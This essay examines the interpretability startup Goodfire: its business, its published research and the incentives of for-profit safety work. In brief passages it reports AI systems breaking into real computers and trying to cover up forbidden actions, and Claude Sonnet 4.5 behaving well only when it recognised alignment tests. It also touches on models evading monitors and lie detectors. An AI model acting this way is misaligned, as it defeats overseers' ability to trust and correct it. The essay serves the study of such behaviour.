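The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher who defends the study of single neurons. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reporting, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise, presumably as an independent company.

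The timing suggests that safety was a large part of the attraction, since OpenAI's systems had just broken into other people's computers and it had an urgent reason to find out why. But an offer to buy a company is poor evidence of demand for its services. OpenAI may have wanted the researchers, or tools that would improve its models as well as explain them, and may have wanted to keep both away from its rivals. The price was also never tested, because no sale took place.

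An acquisition by OpenAI would have made Goodfire's investors a good deal of money but ended its usefulness as an outside assessor. Its researchers could have kept studying OpenAI's models, with better access than they have now, but as OpenAI employees. Other laboratories would have had good reason to stop sharing their models with Goodfire. By staying independent, Goodfire kept the chance to sell the same tools to OpenAI's competitors.

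### A deadline for auditors

Government pressure may create more buyers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

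The Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't guarantee demand as a legal requirement would. A company that missed the deadline would embarrass itself and annoy the White House, but the commitment has less force than the laws that require listed companies to have their accounts audited. The Accord could still change buying decisions, as voluntary security audits like Goodfire's own already do.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord. Altman promised on 12 September to admit evaluators, more than two weeks before the signing, so the Accord can't have been the original reason. The Accord may make the arrangement harder to abandon once public attention fades.

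Six buyers could support a small industry. A single firm serving all six would need to charge them an average of about $1.7 million each per year to take in $10 million annually, which is comparable to the seven-figure contracts Goodfire has reportedly signed with large companies. In practice, several firms would share the work, and Goodfire could not easily act as an independent auditor of Anthropic, which is one of its investors. The market would grow if the same expectation spread to the many companies that adapt and deploy other developers' models.

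How much of this money reaches interpretability companies depends on what the auditors have to examine. The companies being audited must hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. If the standards mainly require a company to keep proper records, restrict access and follow its own procedures, an accounting or security firm could do most of the work without looking inside a model. Goodfire's tools would become necessary only if an auditor had to establish what a model has learned, or whether it behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

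## How the sources of revenue shape research

Critics of for-profit safety research fear that customers will end up choosing what the researchers study. Their argument has three steps:

1. Customers pay for results they can measure in their own products. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model*, a sales page, accordingly advertises 58% fewer hallucinations and about 30% more viable candidate materials.
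2. Researchers spend their time on whatever brings in money, because the company needs it to survive.
3. They neglect work whose benefits go mainly to outsiders.

Startups that depend on customer revenue would tend to neglect worst-case validation, which tests whether a monitor still works when an attacker, or the model itself, is trying to get past it. A customer who wants fewer false statements cares about the typical answer and has little reason to pay for such tests. Startups would also tend to neglect publishing negative results, which can save other laboratories months of effort but bring the company little benefit and may put off buyers.

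### The teacher and the test

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides a standard economic model of this distortion. In one example, a school pays teachers according to students' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they will also shift time from teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to the basic skills tested. In the model, the burden of work depends on the total attention a worker gives to all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives for competing tasks should be. A fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of part of the job.

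Under the model, an employer may also do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why a newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary.

Goodfire's researchers are like freelancers when they work on a contract and like staff reporters when investors fund them. A school wants its students to be curious even though it can't measure curiosity, so it has a reason to pay teachers a fixed wage. But a customer may not care whether other companies' models are safe, and a customer who doesn't care has no reason to pay the fixed wage that would protect public research.

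The distortion shrinks when the same work serves both purposes. Suppose a company has N researchers who spend a share x of their time on paid work, and each month of paid work yields a fraction s of the public benefit of a month spent purely on public research. A simple formula, which is not in the 1991 article, gives the number of full-time public researchers that would do as much good:

N × [(1 − x) + s·x] = N × [1 − (1 − s)x]

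If a company's 50 researchers spend 80% of their time on paid work, and a fraction s of that work also benefits public research, the company contributes as much as 10 full-time public researchers when s is 0, 20 when s is 0.25, and 40 when s is 0.75. Building software to collect activity from a very large model probably has a high s, because safety researchers need it as much as customers do. Building a pirate persona has an s close to 0. Confidential work can also have a low s, even when it concerns safety, because only the customer learns from it.

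### The argument for profit

Before he co-founded Goodfire, Eric Ho responded to this worry mostly by discussing N. In *Some for profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023), he argued that a nonprofit can grow only as fast as donations allow, while venture capital would bring safety work new money and a different pool of talent. He guessed that companies would spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, as they do in finance and cybersecurity. By the formula above, a company of 50 with an s of 0.25 would match a donor-funded group of 20, even though the company would spend most of its time on customers.

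Ho also thought commercial work should overlap with safety research, and suggested businesses that could not improve their products without it. For example, a company that automates recruiters' phone interviews would have to explain its model's decisions, especially where bias is a concern. He warned that most venture-backed companies fail, and that a business selling evaluations would have to compete with nonprofits that offered them for free.

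Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replied under the post that the pressures on a company to make a profit are much more tangible than the pressures to pursue safety. He imagined a firm that sets out to evaluate the most powerful models but finds that only a few companies build them, while many others will pay for tests of ordinary applications. Each step away from the original aim is easy to justify as good for growth. The firm also takes on investors who came for the product and employees who want to ship it. Hobbhahn thought profitable safety work was possible but hard. Another commenter objected that only people with another source of funding could avoid these pressures, and that most alignment researchers had none.

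Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation itself. In *The case for AGI safety products*, it argues that some tools and research both make advanced AI meaningfully safer and earn a profit. This is compatible with Hobbhahn's earlier warning, since he had objected only to businesses whose aims conflict. The discussion of *AI safety needs startups* includes a similar argument for companies, that they get better access to capital and to the industries where monitors have to work. It also includes the complaint that AI safety companies have so far been very bad at sticking to their principles.

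In Goodfire's April 2025 funding announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified investing in the company by calling mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for turning black-box networks into systems that people can understand and steer. That reason does not depend on sales. Goodfire argues that real applications give its research empirical feedback, but its *The World Inside Neural Networks* also defends curiosity-driven research on the grounds that fundamental knowledge has historically turned out to be very useful.

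### What Goodfire has published

If customers were crowding out public research, Goodfire's list of publications should show it. By 11 June 2026, Goodfire's research page listed 36 dated items, one of which summarises another. The table puts each of the other 35 in one category, based on the main result stated in its title or, for work described in earlier sections, on its contents. "Scientific discovery" means findings about the world outside the model. "Basic research" means findings about how networks work, or about methods for studying them, that have no more specific use.

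| Kind of work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 11 June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customization | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Capability work | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety assurance | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Scientific discovery | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Basic research | 0 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Total | 2 | 16 | 17 | 35 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Rakuten's filter for personal data counts as capability work because it screens users' text and provides little evidence about whether a model is safe. The study of models that keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer also counts as capability work because it saves tokens, though it bears on whether written reasoning can be trusted. A paper on steering along curves counts as basic research because it is about the method. Basic research would still be the largest group if all three were moved.

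Basic research's share of the items fell from 69% in 2025 to 41% in the first part of 2026. The share Goodfire itself labels "fundamental research" fell similarly, from 11 of 16 items to 8 of 17. But the 2026 column covers little more than five months. At that pace, Goodfire would publish about 16 basic items in the full year, compared with 11 in 2025. Applied work grew faster but did not replace basic research. At least four later pieces would also count as basic: two on the geometry of models' internal activity, from June and July, and two on neurons, from October and November.

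Customization, the first thing Goodfire sold, was the only category that disappeared. Hobbhahn's scenario, in which easy commercial work drives out safety work, doesn't fit this record well. Goodfire published three safety items in five months, more than in the previous two years. One of them, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, reports a result that is unwelcome for companies that advertise good safety scores.

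However, the count is a poor measure of how Goodfire's staff spend their time. It gives a major study the same weight as a short note. Seven of the eleven basic items from 2025 are links to papers hosted elsewhere, and outside researchers led some of them. One, a survey of research on circuits, has a first author at Anthropic. A company may publish nearly all of its basic papers because they help with recruiting, while contracts can keep work on customers' models private, so capability work is probably the most undercounted category. The count would also miss failed projects and any findings that Goodfire gives only to OpenAI.

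None of the 35 titles reports that a method Goodfire sells has failed, or that one of its monitors survived a determined attack. The closest is a paper on predicting rare failures with 30 times fewer test runs. Goodfire deserves credit for including inconvenient results in its papers, but readers have to look past the titles to find them. For example, a Llama model got all its facts wrong under strong steering, and a fine-tuned model matched Rakuten's probes.

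A bigger limitation is that customers probably didn't pay for most of this research. Goodfire raised $207 million from investors in advance, and that money did not depend on any particular sale, so it worked somewhat like Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. The record so far shows what a well-funded company does before it has to support itself with revenue.

### An essay without a buyer

Cammarata spent many months studying whether researchers need SAEs at all to untangle a network's neurons, a question no customer is known to have asked. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs have grown in a way that makes sense. For example, one neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were arbitrary.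 Cammarata calls this pattern of growth recursive generalization.

Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and now judges 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He counts strong positive and strong negative activity separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 estimated that about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable. Better tools and newer models explain part of the difference, but Cammarata warns that the figures also depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activations. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

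Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, followed it on 10 November with measurements on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its mixture-of-experts layers raised the model's loss, the standard measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, lowering the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about 6%. An AI agent then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because a description such as "Colorado" rules out most random passages. In a harder test, the second model used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, and recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing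 the neuron. The researchers concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

Some evidence that steering works comes from outside Goodfire. As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Single neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, but Shone and Dunlap still published the unfavourable comparison with classifiers.

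The critics mostly dispute how much the essay changes. Potts called it a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. He is familiar with Goodfire's research, having co-written Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues' *Why Larger Models Learn More*, one of the basic papers in the count. Hilton objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found it interesting but not a significant update.

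Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Describing what a neuron does identifies one part of a model, but the model's behaviour depends on how its parts work together. Even 1,000 neurons have 499,500 possible pairs. Cammarata says that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

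The essay also shows how research with no direct buyer can still have commercial value. If Cammarata is right, the SAEs behind Ember, Goodfire's old product, are unnecessary for many purposes. But he recommends studying neurons with experiments "at agentic scale", which is close to what Silico sells.

Optimism clearly helped the essay find readers, but there is no evidence that it helped Goodfire find customers. The essay's title makes a much bolder claim than the words "working hypothesis" beneath it. The reaction was enthusiastic. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, and MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata the day after it drew wide attention, though the press coverage also included sceptics. Goodfire had already made hope part of its public message in July 2025, when Ho published the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Its talks with OpenAI,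 reported by The Information, had begun before the essay appeared.

### The same turn without steering customers

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a useful comparison because it sells no steering, yet has moved away from SAEs and ambitious basic research. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, using whichever method worked. Nanda's own views had changed by July of that year, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him.

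Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with few active features. The team now considers relying on this measure a serious mistake, because nobody could tell what a lower reconstruction error would let an SAE do. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, which Kramár co-wrote, reported these failures earlier in 2025. The team still considers SAEs good for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

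One example of practical work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have stopped misbehaving in alignment tests, but it had also become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction for that awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better at this than simpler ways of finding steering directions.

DeepMind's experience suggests that disappointing research results alone were enough to make a good team move away from SAEs. Goodfire may have been responding to the same evidence, as well as to weak sales, when it deprecated its SAE-based API two months later. AxBench, published a year earlier, had also reported disappointing results for SAEs.

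Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is the need to find out why Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The DeepMind and Anthropic teams still face commercial pressure, since their employers sell models and need to find the faults in them, but nobody was paying either team for feature steering.

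Judging research by measured tasks can distort it even when no customer sets the tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that a field which judges itself this way will keep whatever beats simpler methods and lose the work that produces understanding. Richard Ngo, commenting on DeepMind's announcement, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their discoveries would be used. Nanda and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They want some researchers to follow their curiosity, and they warn that a lie detector could pass every test by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" but still miss strategic deception. However, they think the field already does more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. If so, researchers' tastes partly offset customers' influence on research at a company like Goodfire.

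The comparison also supports Goodfire's claim about feedback. A paying customer would not have accepted reconstruction error as a measure of success, and might have exposed the problem sooner. In Rakuten's filter, for example, SAE features showed the advantage on unfamiliar data that DeepMind had predicted but mostly failed to find. This was one task, and Goodfire had a stake in the result, but it is still scientific evidence that came from a customer's problem.

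Negative results are rare in any case. A long-standing critic of interpretability thanked Nanda in a comment for writing DeepMind's announcement, adding that "most people pivot quietly."

### What a public benefit corporation owes

If Goodfire is a Delaware company, as most venture-backed startups are, the state's General Corporation Law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't say how much weight each should get. Directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that someone of sound judgment would approve.

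Enforcement is weak. Only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. A user harmed by a model that Goodfire had examined could not sue on those grounds. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but unless its charter says otherwise, it doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

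Goodfire's stated purpose, to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI, also differs from a promise to make AI safe. Cammarata's essay and a paper on how a model does arithmetic both serve that purpose directly, whether or not they lead to sales. A confidential safety assessment arguably serves it less well, because the public can't read the findings.

Investors knew about Goodfire's legal structure. Salesforce Ventures, which invested in the company, introduces it in *AI Needs Interpretability* as a research company and public benefit corporation. Venture investors usually negotiate board seats, regular financial reports and a veto over major decisions such as a sale, but Goodfire's terms are private. With enough votes, shareholders can elect directors who care less about the public purpose, or remove that purpose from the charter. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote to remove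 it, but since 2020 a majority has been enough by default. Investors can also decline to fund the next round, a risk that even a public benefit corporation has to take seriously if it spends more than it earns.

### Research on models nobody else can see

As Goodfire has moved from studying open models to studying customers' private ones, its results have become harder to check. Anyone could download the SAEs behind Ember and repeat its steering experiments. The neuron study also used an open model and came with a public atlas of neurons. But outsiders may be unable to repeat a study of a customer's private model, even if the customer allows Goodfire to describe it.

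testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's neuron research but regretted that nobody knows whether it applies to laboratories' unpublished models. Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI may be able to find out. If neurons in OpenAI's models turn out to be just as legible, both companies will have reason to say so. If they don't, OpenAI might regard the details as confidential, and Goodfire would have little commercial reason to press for publication. Outsiders could not tell that silence from a project that had never started.

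Silico raises a similar problem, because Goodfire owns the agent that plans and runs the experiments. A subscriber can publish a result, but other researchers may need their own subscription to repeat it exactly. Goodfire's secrecy has already led to speculation about its work. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam denied internet rumours that the company has hidden research agendas.

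Work for private customers can still produce public research. Rakuten let its researchers publish with Goodfire's, including results that were unfavorable to the product. Goodfire could ask in other contracts for permission to publish methods and failures, but not the customer's data. A customer would be more likely to agree before the work begins, when neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing.
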